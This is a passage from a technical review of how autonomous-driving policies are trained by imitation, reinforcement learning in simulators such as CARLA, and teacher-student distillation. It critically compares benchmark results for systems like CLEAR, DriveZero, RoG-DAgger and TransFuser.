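Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that an imitator's shortfall relative to the expert need only grow linearly with the number of steps. They assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the network can represent the expert exactly, and that training maximises the probability of the expert's actions. These assumptions suit a choice among fixed actions better than continuous steering. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer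 and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that errors can grow exponentially, even when the physical system is stable. An error of 1 millimetre that grows by 5% a step reaches 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

That result applies to smooth policies that choose one action at a time with at most simple random noise. It also covers offline RL that learns only from an expert's recordings, so adding a reward without interaction does not avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues could avoid the growth with more varied demonstrations or with policies that commit to several actions at once. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, saw a similar pattern in simulated robot arms. Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while policies that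 committed to 25 actions did much better. Compounding may not be the whole explanation, because Park and Levine cite work in which a policy that chose every action separately, from a delayed observation, did equally well.

### More inputs, more misleading cues

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that imitates a driver from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking lasts for many frames, the light predicts it very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light only comes on after the car has started braking. With the dashboard masked, the same network learns to look at the pedestrian. *Causal confusion* is this mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the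 expert's action as its cause.

They also cite an experiment in a realistic video game. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them, but it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4 for the other policy and drove little more than half as far.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the most common form the *copycat problem*. Suppose an expert waits at a red light for 100 steps and then drives for 100. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action gets 199 of the 200 actions right. But when it drives on its own, it never leaves the light, because its own previous action was always to wait. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the inputs reveal the previous action. A speedometer or a memory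 of past images can reveal it, so the memory that helps with hidden cyclists also makes copying easier.

In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy trained by imitation learned to copy its previous command. It differed from the expert by a median of 0.02 metres per second on unseen recordings, but completed none of its 60 missions. Replacing the previous command with one from another moment changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image changed it by 0.01. Without the previous command, the policy copied the measured velocity instead. DAgger did not stop this copying on the expert's recordings.

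Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that these examples have no hidden causes, since the policy observes both the pedestrian and the light. They think the policy's own actions lead it to situations unlike the training data, which is also why errors compound. With unlimited data that cover every situation, imitation would learn the right rule. But expert recordings don't cover every situation, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case where copying an input fits the demonstrations exactly, so more of the same data cannot help.

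On either account, interaction can help, because a policy that brakes only after its own brake light comes on will hit things in a simulator and lose reward. To use this effect, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs masked, ran it with different masks, and kept the mask that earned the highest returns. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes.

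Interaction corrects a policy's reliance on a cue only if that cue sometimes fails during training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so RL policies can learn to run right instead of reaching the coin. If every simulated ambulance has both a siren and visible flashing lights, a driving policy can likewise learn to respond only to the lights.

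Giving the policy fewer sensors doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained by imitation may not match the expert when their inputs differ. If a human driver brakes for a siren and the policy has only a camera, training will link the braking to whatever is in the image. Most of this work concerns imitation, and it has produced many separate fixes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that nobody has shown that a fix for one kind of confusion works for another.

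### Why there is no usable bound for new conditions

None of these results gives a useful upper limit on how often a large driving network will fail in conditions it wasn't trained on. One obstacle is the network's size. The 2021 bound by Huang and colleagues contains a complexity term of roughly √(C/m), where m is the number of training examples. If C is the number of weights, a network with 10 million weights and a million training examples gives √10 ≈ 3.2, which makes the bound useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Other measures of complexity may give smaller numbers, but Huang and colleagues don't calculate a bound for a network of this kind.

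The change of conditions is the harder obstacle. Their theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the DAgger guarantee applies to the environment in which the policy trained. Spencer and colleagues allow the policy to meet some situations more often than the expert did, by up to a factor C. If the expert met ice in one of every 10,000 steps and the policy meets it in one of every 100, C is at least 100. If the expert never met ice, C is infinite and their bound gives no guarantee. Two simulators could produce the same results in every dry-road episode but differ in how the tyres grip on ice, and dry-road data could not show which is right.

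## Driving policies trained on camera and LiDAR input in simulators

Nearly all reinforcement learning on raw sensor input takes place in simulators, usually CARLA. At each step, CARLA moves the traffic, renders what the car's cameras and LiDAR would measure, and applies the policy's steering, throttle and brake commands. It also stores the exact position of every vehicle and the colour of every traffic light. Once trained, the policies described here drive on sensor data and route directions, but their training all used this privileged information in some form, even if only to calculate the reward.

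### Why the reward rarely trains the image encoder

In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) tested strict end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which the reward trains every layer. They trained three networks of different sizes on images from one front camera. After 10 million steps in a simulated town, the networks crossed fewer than 10% of the intersections on their test routes.

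They instead trained the network in two phases. In the first, an image encoder learned from labels supplied by CARLA to predict *affordances*, properties of the scene that matter for driving, such as the state of the traffic light and the distance from the lane centre. It also learned from CARLA's labels to classify each pixel as road, moving obstacle and so on. In the second, they froze the encoder and used the reward to train only the layers after it. The method is called "implicit affordances" because those layers received the encoder's internal features, not its explicit predictions.

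This policy crossed 62% of the intersections. The rate fell to 42% when the team left the pixel labels out of the first phase, and to zero with a frozen, untrained encoder. A better-trained encoder and a finer choice of steering angles later raised the policy's success rate to 76%. The policy won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge. In dense traffic in the benchmark's training town, it succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 71% for a strong imitation-trained policy.

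The reward also gave the policy a lot of help by setting a desired speed at each moment, which fell towards zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. When Toromanoff and colleagues replaced this with a constant desired speed, the policy had to learn braking from the penalties for collisions and red-light violations. It then passed only 31% of traffic lights legally, compared with about 98% with the original reward. The lights were green about 25% of the time, so it had learned almost nothing about them. The original policy did find red lights in the image by itself, but it learned how to slow down for them from the desired speeds in the reward.

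Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, approached the same difficulty with both a camera and a LiDAR. They turned each into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with the laser points seen from above and the route drawn in. A network compressed recent pictures into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers describing the situation. From those numbers it learned to reconstruct both pictures and to draw a bird's-eye map of the road and nearby vehicles, which CARLA supplied during training. The driving policy learned from the latent state by soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that maximises the expected sum of

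r − log π(a | z)

where r is the reward, z is the latent state and π is the probability of the chosen action a. The second term rewards variety. In a choice among fixed actions, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the reward and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, so the policy keeps trying alternatives until the reward clearly favours one. A collision cost 200 points, about as much as the car earned in 25 steps at its desired speed of 8 metres per second.

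The policy learned to drive among 100 other vehicles, while four standard RL algorithms with the same kind of encoder but no reconstruction task barely learned. This is good evidence that the reconstruction task helps. It is little evidence about safety, because the comparison measured average return rather than collisions. It also doesn't show whether LiDAR helps, because no version drove with the camera alone.

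The reconstructed map also gave some insight into failures. In one collision at an intersection, the map did not contain the other car. The map's average pixel error was only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Chen, Li and Tomizuka describe as highly accurate, but a missing car can have little effect on this average. If a car covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels and its absence changes one of the three colour channels, the average error rises by 20 / (4,096 × 3), or less than 0.002.

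### Learning with help from the simulator's exact state

*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) makes more use of privileged information. It builds two *world models*, the predictive networks that model-based RL uses for practice drives.

1. The first world model receives a bird's-eye map of CARLA's exact state and learns to predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode will continue. A privileged policy learns by RL inside it.
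2. The second world model receives images from several cameras and readings from a motion sensor. It learns to match the internal states of the first model, both for the current moment and for predicted future ones.
3. The sensor policy learns by RL inside the second world model, with the first model's reward predictions as its guide.

In the matching step, Yang, Jia and colleagues draw one future from the sensor model and feed it to both models. If each model drew its own random future, and both correctly gave a van a 50% chance of yielding, their futures would differ half the time, and training would penalise the sensor model for a difference due only to chance.

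Training the policy of Yang, Jia and colleagues took the equivalent of 64 days on one high-end processor. Once trained, the policy needs no privileged map, so it is a real example of reinforcement learning producing a policy that acts on raw sensor input, though it doesn't use LiDAR. The results don't fully support the paper's claim that it surpasses imitation learning by a large margin. Its driving score on Bench2Drive's public leaderboard is 74, far above the 46 usually quoted for UniAD but below the 84 of TransFuser++, which learned by imitation from camera and LiDAR input.

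In *MTA-RL* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a transformer fuses images from three front cameras with a LiDAR grid covering 32 by 32 metres, and predicts nine explicit affordances. Six are measurements, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead or to a pedestrian, and three are yes-or-no warnings for red lights, stop signs and imminent hazards. The transformer learned from 220,000 labelled frames, without rewards. A separate policy receives the nine predictions plus the car's speed and its last two commands, and learns to drive by SAC. The policy has only these twelve numbers as input, and training it for 2 million steps took 13 hours on a consumer graphics card.

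The drawback of this efficient design is its fixed interface, like that of a modular system. Of the nine values, for example, only the general hazard warning can indicate a car approaching from the side. Training on the reward can improve how the policy uses the nine values, but it cannot change what the fusion network extracts from the sensors.

MTA-RL drove further than Roach but collided more often. With 60 other vehicles in Town01, MTA-RL covered 76% of the route distance, while Roach, which drives on the simulator's exact state, covered 60%. MTA-RL collided in 7 of 30 episodes and Roach in 1. Each episode ended at the first violation, so a policy that drove further also had more chances to crash. But distance doesn't explain the whole difference, because MTA-RL had seven collisions in about 13 kilometres and Roach had one in about 9. The collision counts are small, but they don't support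 a claim that MTA-RL drives more safely.

Another baseline, a rebuilt version of the privileged world-model policy Think2Drive, was probably too weak, so beating it by a wide margin means little. The team had to rebuild the policy because its code was not public, and their version covered 12% of the distance in Town01. Li et al. (2024) had reported expert-level driving and full route completion for the original on a harder set of CARLA scenarios.

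### CLEAR: correcting a planned path

CLEAR uses PPO to correct the path and speed that a frozen vision-language-action model plans. Shi and colleagues first trained this model, which has about 1 billion parameters, on 3.1 million examples of expert driving. Their formulas allow for several cameras, but the model they trained uses only one and no LiDAR. It is multimodal only because it takes speed, route and text as inputs alongside the image.

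At each of four fixed distances ahead, CLEAR corrects the path's sideways position:

yᵢ = clip( ŷᵢ + Δyᵢ )

Here ŷᵢ is the planned sideways position at distance i, Δyᵢ is the learned correction, and "clip" keeps the result within fixed limits. The target speed is corrected in the same way. Suppose the model plans to pass a parked van at 8 metres per second on a path 0.5 metres left of centre. Corrections of +0.6 metres and −3 metres per second would give the van more room and slow the car to 5 metres per second. An ordinary controller then turns the corrected path into steering, throttle and brake. PPO treats that controller as part of the environment, so it only has to learn which corrections lead to more reward.

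The remaining difficulty was computational. Each CARLA server uses about 6 GB of graphics memory and often crashes during training. Shi and colleagues therefore ran 64 simulators on 32 older processors and the driving model on 8 newer ones, connected over a network. Collecting 100 million samples took six days, or about three samples per second from each simulator.

CLEAR's driving score rose from 18 to 40 on longest6 v2, a benchmark of long CARLA routes, and its average route completion rose from 21% to 47%. A version built on an older model improved from 13.11 to 37.44, with the same success rate of 25%. Because the gains were similar from two starting models, the improvement is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run.

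The amount of training mattered a great deal:

| Samples | Samples per PPO batch | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | – | 18.43 | 0% |
| 10 million | 1,024 | 12.72 | 0% |
| 40 million | 4,096 | 25.31 | 14% |
| 100 million | 16,384 | 39.89 | 25% |

After 10 million samples the policy drove worse than before reward training, so a team with a smaller budget could reasonably have concluded that RL does not work here. But the batch size grew with the number of samples, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Perhaps 100 million samples in small batches would also have failed, or 10 million in large batches would have done better.

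Shi and colleagues also trained a version that output steering, throttle and brake directly, without the planned path. It scored 33.91 and succeeded on 19% of routes. They think it did worse because it discarded what the model had learned about planning paths. That is plausible, but it succeeded on only two fewer routes than the version with the planned path (7 against 9), and they report no repeated runs of either. Both versions improved considerably on the starting policy, which is the stronger finding.

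### Why long routes separate policies that short routes do not

Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one safety-critical scenario, such as a merge or a vehicle that brakes suddenly. *BLUE* (2026) describes Longest6 v2 as having 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, each with fast background traffic and 5 to 21 scenarios drawn from seven types.

Small differences in reliability grow over a long route. If a policy handles each scenario with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a route with n scenarios with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a policy succeeds on 90% of routes with one scenario and 35% of routes with ten. At p = 0.8, it succeeds on 80% and 11%. The driving score behaves similarly because its penalties multiply.

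Long routes also test abilities that short routes barely require. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an imitation-trained policy's planned path could break down completely when the next navigation point was far away, or behind the car in a roundabout. Removing the network layer responsible raised the score by about 7 points on the long routes of longest6 v2, but by only 2 on the short routes of Bench2Drive.

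A policy can do well on Bench2Drive and poorly on longest6 v2. HiP-AD, which was trained by imitation, succeeds on 69.1% of Bench2Drive routes, compared with 69.5% for CLEAR, a difference of about one route in 220. On longest6 v2, *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) lists HiP-AD's driving score as 7. SimLingo, the model whose design CLEAR follows, scores slightly lower than HiP-AD on Bench2Drive but three times as high on longest6 v2.

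The Bench2Drive results also show that CLEAR's reward training made some driving skills worse. The older of CLEAR's two versions uses the same underlying model as SimLingo, so the comparison is fairly direct. CLEAR scored higher than SimLingo on giving way (69% against 53%) and overtaking (66% against 57%), but lower on traffic signs (68% against 82%) and emergency braking (83% against 88%). The lower traffic-sign score is surprising because the reward heavily penalised red-light and stop-sign violations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that reward training on particular cases can erase more general driving knowledge. CLEAR's frozen layers prevent the encoder from forgetting, but a learned correction can still override a good plan.

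### How strong is the evidence for CLEAR?

A success rate of 25% on longest6 v2 is 9 of 36 routes. If these routes were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 41%. For the starting policy, which had no successes in 36 routes, it would run from zero to about 10%. So the improvement is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. These intervals leave out variation between training runs, which could be large.

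Comparisons with other teams' policies are less reliable. Shi and colleagues report that SimLingo completes 20% of the distance on longest6 v2 and scores 13, while Zhong and colleagues report 70% and 22 for the same policy. A few unlucky routes cannot explain such a large difference in completion rate. The two teams may have used different conditions for ending a route, such as a collision. Until someone runs CLEAR and the other policies under identical rules, differences of a few points between papers deserve little weight.

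With that caution, the published driving scores look like this:

| Policy | Reward training | Bench2Drive | longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | no | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | no | 85.1 | 13 or 22 |
| TransFuser++ | no | 84.2 | 23 |
| MindDrive | yes | 78.0 | 6 |
| CLEAR | yes | 86.8 | 40 |
| TransFuser v6, smaller training set | no | 89.3 | 42 |
| RoG-DAgger | no | 90.1 | 45 |

Shi and colleagues present CLEAR as the new state of the art on both benchmarks, but TransFuser v6 had higher published scores seven months earlier. Nguyen and colleagues trained TransFuser v6 on camera and LiDAR data to imitate an expert, a rule-based driver with access to CARLA's exact state. Their main idea was to change this expert. Ordinarily, the expert brakes for vehicles that the sensors of the student, the model being trained, cannot detect, so the training data include braking without a visible cause.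 They restricted the expert to what the student's sensors could detect and made it more cautious in darkness and rain. With the same amount of data, this alone raised the longest6 v2 score from 22.5 to 34.1. Changing how the network receives its route raised the score to 42.1, averaged over three training runs. A larger and more varied dataset then brought the Bench2Drive score to 95.

In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported that collisions caused about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, although its training data contained hardly any near-collisions. Their method, RoG-DAgger, lets the policy drive until ordinary braking would no longer prevent a crash but some other manoeuvre still would. The expert then takes over, and the policy learns from the expert's correction. Mixing about 51,000 such samples with the original data raised the longest6 v2 score from 22 to 45. CLEAR used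 100 million RL samples, but the two counts are hardly comparable because each expert sample contains a correct answer, while each RL sample contains only a reward.

These results weaken the argument that imitation cannot cope with long routes. They also suggest that a policy needs either practice in the situations its own driving creates or demonstrations it can follow, and that a reward is only one way to provide these. MindDrive's score of 6 on the long routes is consistent with this, since *SimWAM* (2026) describes MindDrive as using online RL to refine high-level decisions. RL is most attractive where no good expert exists. CARLA has an excellent one, which gives imitation an advantage that it may not have elsewhere.

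### Which towns and traffic were new

Toromanoff and colleagues ran the strongest test in this group of how a reward-trained policy handles unfamiliar surroundings, and one of the oldest. They trained one policy in a single American-style town, where traffic lights hang on the far side of the intersection. It crossed 43% of intersections in an unseen American-style town, but only 2% in an unseen European-style town, where the lights are on the near side. A second policy, trained in three towns including a European one, crossed 36% in the unseen American-style town and 58% in the European-style one. More varied training solved the problem of where to look for the light, but it didn't improve driving in the unseen American-style town.

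Chen, Li and Tomizuka tested their policy in the same town where they trained it, with the other vehicles in new positions. The MTA-RL team trained its driving policy only in Town03 with 60 vehicles, then tested it in Town01 and Town02 with 20, 40 and 60. They call this zero-shot generalisation, but the fusion network had learned from frames collected in "various" CARLA towns. These may have included Town01 and Town02, so only the policy that acts on the twelve numbers had certainly not been trained on either town. Town01 and Town02 also have simpler layouts than Town03, and the same program controlled the traffic in all three.

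Shi and colleagues report no test of CLEAR in a town held out from training. Its longest6 v2 routes lie in Town01 to Town06, and Zhong and colleagues class both that benchmark and Bench2Drive as familiar to policies of the SimLingo type. CLEAR was also tested on nuScenes, the collection of real drives. Without having trained on real footage, it predicted the human driver's position over the next three seconds with an average error of 0.49 metres, a lower error than several policies trained on that data. The result is encouraging for its perception, but the test was open-loop, so it doesn't show that the learned corrections would work on a real road.

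Fail2Drive, a newer CARLA benchmark, tests policies on scenarios with unfamiliar objects and situations, such as a completely blocked road. Zhong and colleagues found that SimLingo's success rate fell from 79% on familiar scenarios to 55% on the new ones, and RoG-DAgger's from 80% to 63%. TransFuser++ had the highest driving score on the new scenarios, and they think its LiDAR may be the reason. They tested no policy post-trained with rewards, so their results don't show whether CLEAR's gains would carry over to unfamiliar obstacles.

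## Driving policies that copy a teacher trained on ground-truth data

Reinforcement learning (RL) on sensor data is slow, as CLEAR's training showed, because every step requires rendering images and running a large vision network. Roach reduced this computation in 2021 by first using RL to train a small *teacher* network to drive from the exact state of a simulated scene, a list of numbers such as the position and speed of every road user. Developers then freeze the teacher and run it on scenes with both the exact state and matching camera images. A *student* network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs from a single camera's images, the car's own motion and the route.

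Training the teacher on ground-truth data saves computation because its inputs are much smaller than camera images. In DriveZero, which Xiaomi published in September 2026, the teacher receives at most about 10,000 numbers per step, while the images from the student's four cameras contain almost 6 million. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that rendering camera images during RL would have made the simulation about 6,000 times slower.

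### Planners that never see a pixel

Much of the recent progress concerns only the teacher. CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple reward, much like the one described earlier for CLEAR, is enough to train one.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) introduced GIGAFLOW, which trains a driving policy by *self-play*. Copies of one network drive all the vehicles in a simulated world, each toward its own goal, so the traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves. The policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of this driving, without human data. One machine with eight graphics processors simulated 42 years of driving per hour.

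In a long test, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, which *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) defines as collisions or leaving the road. But the surrounding traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. If all the copies shared an odd habit, such as always yielding to the left, it might cause no incidents in the test but many among human drivers. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that the policy also beat the previous best planners in recorded scenes with human traffic. That result is better evidence, although the scenes are much shorter.

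An attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW with open-source software, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, fell short of the original's performance. In late 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, released an open version that they say matches the original on standard planning benchmarks and needs one graphics processor instead of eight. With eight, it simulates 10.5 million agent steps per second, or about 12 days of driving every second if a step lasts a tenth of a second. TerraZero, a similar simulator, reaches 2.8 million steps per second on eight processors of another type. According to *TerraZero* (2026), simulators that render images, such as CARLA, run at tens of frames per second.

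None of these planners takes camera images as input, so their scores measure driving with perfect perception. Using one in a real car requires either a perception stage that estimates the ground-truth inputs or a student that learns to drive without them. Xiong and colleagues chose a student partly because their teacher had trained on clean data and was sensitive to errors in its input.

### How DriveZero's teacher learned

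He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built both a teacher and a student in *DriveZero*. The teacher, DriveRL, has only 5.7 million parameters. They trained it with PPO, starting from random weights, in worlds made from 922,703 recorded scenes in nuPlan, a collection of real drives with its own planning benchmark. Each recording supplies the road, the starting positions and a goal based on where the human driver later went. The teacher then drives for up to 22 seconds. In half the worlds, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements; in the rest, they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead.

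Once the teacher leaves the human's path, a replayed car that enters the recording late could appear on top of the teacher. The simulator therefore adds such a car only if the teacher is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of the human's recorded position and the car would not hit the teacher.

On each ordinary step, the teacher earns

(q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆) / 110

where each q is a score from 0 to 1 for a quality such as comfort, lane keeping or distance from a possible collision, and 110 is the number of steps in an episode. Because the scores multiply, five perfect ones and one of 0.2 earn only a fifth of the full amount, whereas their average would be 0.87. Reaching the goal adds 0.5, and a collision costs 1, as much as a perfect episode earns from driving quality.

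Neither the reward nor the nuPlan score penalizes running a red light. In a separate experiment, He, Hu and colleagues added such a penalty to the reward. Violations fell from 3.9% to 2.0% of the scenes in which the human driver had complied, but all six nuPlan scores also fell by 1 to 3 points, so choosing between the two policies by nuPlan score would favor the one that ran more red lights.

The main results come from three sets of 15-second scenes, scored from 0 to 100:

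| nuPlan test set | Human recording, replayed traffic | Teacher, replayed traffic | Teacher, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 95.0 |

The teacher scores 0.5 to 4 points higher than the human recording in replayed traffic and 14 to 20 points higher in reactive traffic. The larger lead is not evidence of better-than-human driving, because the recorded human path cannot respond to cars that now move differently. The reactive cars also follow the same distance-keeping rule as the cars in half of the training worlds.

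Self-play made little difference on this benchmark. A version that also controlled up to ten other vehicles during training averaged 93.1 over the six tests, compared with 93.0 for the main version. He, Hu and colleagues attribute this to nuPlan's simple traffic, but they used self-play for the policy they put on a small fleet of real cars. That policy is a version of the teacher, which receives objects and a map from separate perception modules. The cars therefore ran a modular system, so their trial is not evidence about the camera-only student.

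### How the student learned from the teacher

DriveZero's vision model was trained separately, without reward or labels, to reproduce the internal features of four existing vision models, whose strengths include detecting object boundaries and estimating depth. The training data mixed web images with driving footage. The student combines this vision model with a planner that proposes 64 four-second paths. It senses the outside world only through cameras, without LiDAR.

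For each recorded scene, training corrects only the proposal closest to the teacher's path:

loss = minimum over m of distance(proposal m, teacher's path)

If the teacher turns at once in half of a set of similar junction scenes and waits in the other half, a student that proposes only one path could learn to stop halfway across. With 64 proposals, the student can learn to turn in one and wait in another. A second part of the network predicts each path's score on six measures used by the NAVSIM benchmark, and the student takes the path with the best predicted total. The student trains entirely on fixed frames, so its mistakes during training never affect what it sees next.

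A comparison by He, Hu and colleagues suggests that the teacher helped the student by showing it how to reach goals missing from the recordings, such as turning right where the human had gone straight, rather than by driving better than the human. With a smaller vision model, a student that copied human paths scored 93.9 on NAVSIM's first version, and one that copied the teacher on the same scenes scored 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 only when the team also had the teacher drive to other goals in those scenes.

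### Teacher and student scores

Xiong and colleagues published higher scores a month after DriveZero. Their teacher learned by self-play in TerraZero. Their student keeps the teacher's decision layers unchanged and learns only to produce, from camera images, the internal features that those layers expect. Both teams tested teacher and student on NAVSIM, and Xiong and colleagues also did so on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders streets reconstructed from real recordings:

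| Test | System | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | DriveZero | 95.8 | 94.8 (95.3 with extra scenes) |
| NAVSIM v1 | TerraTransfer++ | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | DriveZero | 55.6 | 51.5 (57.1 with extra scenes) |
| NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | TerraTransfer++ | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| HUGSIM, 436 scenes | TerraTransfer++ | 56.2 | 54.8 |

The "extra scenes" are 237,000 simulated ones that He, Hu and colleagues added to the student's training data. With them, the student scored higher than its teacher on the hard NAVSIM scenes, even though it copies the teacher and has less information. But the student, unlike the teacher, also learned to rank its proposals by the benchmark's own measures. A low score on one comfort measure, 11 to 18 points compared with the student's 44, also reduced the teacher's overall score. The result therefore doesn't show that the student drives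 more safely than the teacher.

DriveZero's student scored 39.4 on an earlier set of 345 HUGSIM scenes, and 46.6 with the extra training scenes. Xiong and colleagues' student scored 51.8 on the same set, but it had two advantages. It had trained on 300,000 images rendered from HUGSIM's test scenes, while DriveZero had trained on none. It also outputs one action at a time, so the scorer received a stand-in plan that automatically meets the comfort limits. NAVSIM offers a fairer comparison, and Xiong and colleagues' student also leads there, although by only 0.2 points on the first version.

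### The pedestrian behind the van

Averages like these can hide a basic limit of copying. Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 8 metres per second, and in 2% of such scenes a pedestrian is standing behind the van, about to step out. The teacher receives the pedestrian's position, so it brakes in those scenes and keeps its speed in the other 98%. The student's camera images are the same in both cases.

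The closest possible copy reproduces the teacher's average behaviour over all the states that fit the image:

π_student(action | image) = Σ P(state | image) · π_teacher(action | state)

The student therefore brakes with a probability of 2%, whether or not anyone is there. If it always takes the most probable action, it never brakes. A student that outputs a target speed and minimises the squared error would choose 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 0 = 7.84 metres per second, only slightly slower than 8.

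A careful driver would slow down for every such van. Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 1 point and prevents a collision, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Driving on then loses 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 points on average, so slowing down is far better. A policy trained by RL on its own camera images could learn this from its collisions. The teacher never demonstrates slowing down for every van, because its ground-truth data includes which ones have nobody behind them. More data from the same teacher would not help, since none of it would show a car slowing down for a van with nobody behind it.

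### Restricting the teacher or correcting the student

One remedy is to hide from the teacher what the student cannot detect. Nguyen and colleagues improved their student this way in LEAD without extra data, which is the best evidence that the information gap matters in practice. But hiding the pedestrian from the teacher only removes the unexplained braking from the data. A rule-based expert that has no data on her will drive past the van at full speed unless someone programs it to be careful, as Nguyen and colleagues did for darkness and rain. A teacher trained by RL with the restricted view would hit such pedestrians during training and could learn to slow down.

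In the other remedy, DAgger, the teacher labels situations that the student itself reaches. This helps when the pedestrian is visible and the student is still going too fast, because a teacher with full information would rarely get into that situation itself. It cannot help before the pedestrian is visible, because the teacher would still give different labels for identical images.

RoG-DAgger combines the two. Zhong and colleagues had the expert plan around only the road users in the student's field of view. If a vehicle outside that view caused a crash, they discarded the samples leading up to it and kept those from the recovery. The restricted expert drove worse than the usual one, scoring 55 instead of 73 on longest6 v2, but the method that included it produced the better student.

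Most of that improvement seems to come from having the expert correct the student's own driving. A version with an unrestricted expert and simpler rules for when it takes over scored 36 on longest6 v2, closing more than half the gap between SimLingo and the full method. On Bench2Drive, removing the field-of-view restriction lowered the success rate by 2.9 percentage points, and removing the method's takeover rule lowered it by 7.7. Zhong and colleagues trained each reduced version only once, so the smaller difference could partly be chance. Bench2Drive's routes are also short, so its results may understate how much the restriction helps on long ones.

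If a limit on the field of view only cuts off what lies outside the camera's angle, the pedestrian behind the van still counts as visible. DriveRL receives up to 96 road users within 200 metres, and He, Hu and colleagues describe no filter for those hidden from the cameras. If cases like the pedestrian's arise in one scene in a thousand, failing all of them would lower an average NAVSIM score by about 0.1 points.

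### What the computing time buys

The published training times, converted to hours on a single graphics processor, are surprisingly similar:

| Policy | Training with rewards | Training the student |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 5,760 | none |
| Raw2Drive | 1,536 for the whole system | included |
| DriveZero, extra scenes | 2,016 | 608 |
| TerraTransfer++, closed-loop version | 1,536 | 80 |

The table doesn't show that copying a teacher takes less compute overall, because the processors differ in speed and the figures leave out the pretraining of the vision networks. DriveZero's vision model alone processed about 1.6 billion images, counting repeats. Copying a teacher does allow training on far more experience. DriveRL trained on about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, compared with CLEAR's 100 million steps. A finished teacher can also train more students for other camera set-ups, which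 takes 80 hours per student if they resemble the student in TerraTransfer++.

CLEAR's numbers are smaller, but unlike the larger ones, they support the claim that a reward improved a policy while it drove on its own camera images. The nuPlan scores show how well RL can plan with perfect perception, and the student scores show how much of that skill imitation can transfer to cameras.

Some teams now render images with little enough compute that the student can drive during training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) introduced *Gigapixel*, a simulator that draws other vehicles as plain boxes. Its student learns from a teacher's corrections while driving there. *Pictura* (2026) trains by self-play directly on simplified camera views, without copying a teacher. Gigapixel's student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, 8 points below DriveZero's best result but less than 1 point below DriveZero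 without the extra scenes. Most of DriveZero's lead therefore came from those scenes, and the comparison gives little reason to prefer training on fixed frames to practice in a crude simulator.

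## Driving policies trained on worlds rebuilt from road recordings

Gigapixel draws other cars as plain boxes, and CARLA's streets are computer graphics. A policy can also train in copies of real streets, which developers rebuild from recordings made by cars driving there. Their images look much more like a real camera's, and the policy can still leave the path the human driver took.

### From a recording to a street the policy can drive in

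The usual technique is *3D Gaussian splatting*. It represents a street as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, shape, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the computer projects the blobs onto the camera's view and blends the ones that cover each pixel, from front to back:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

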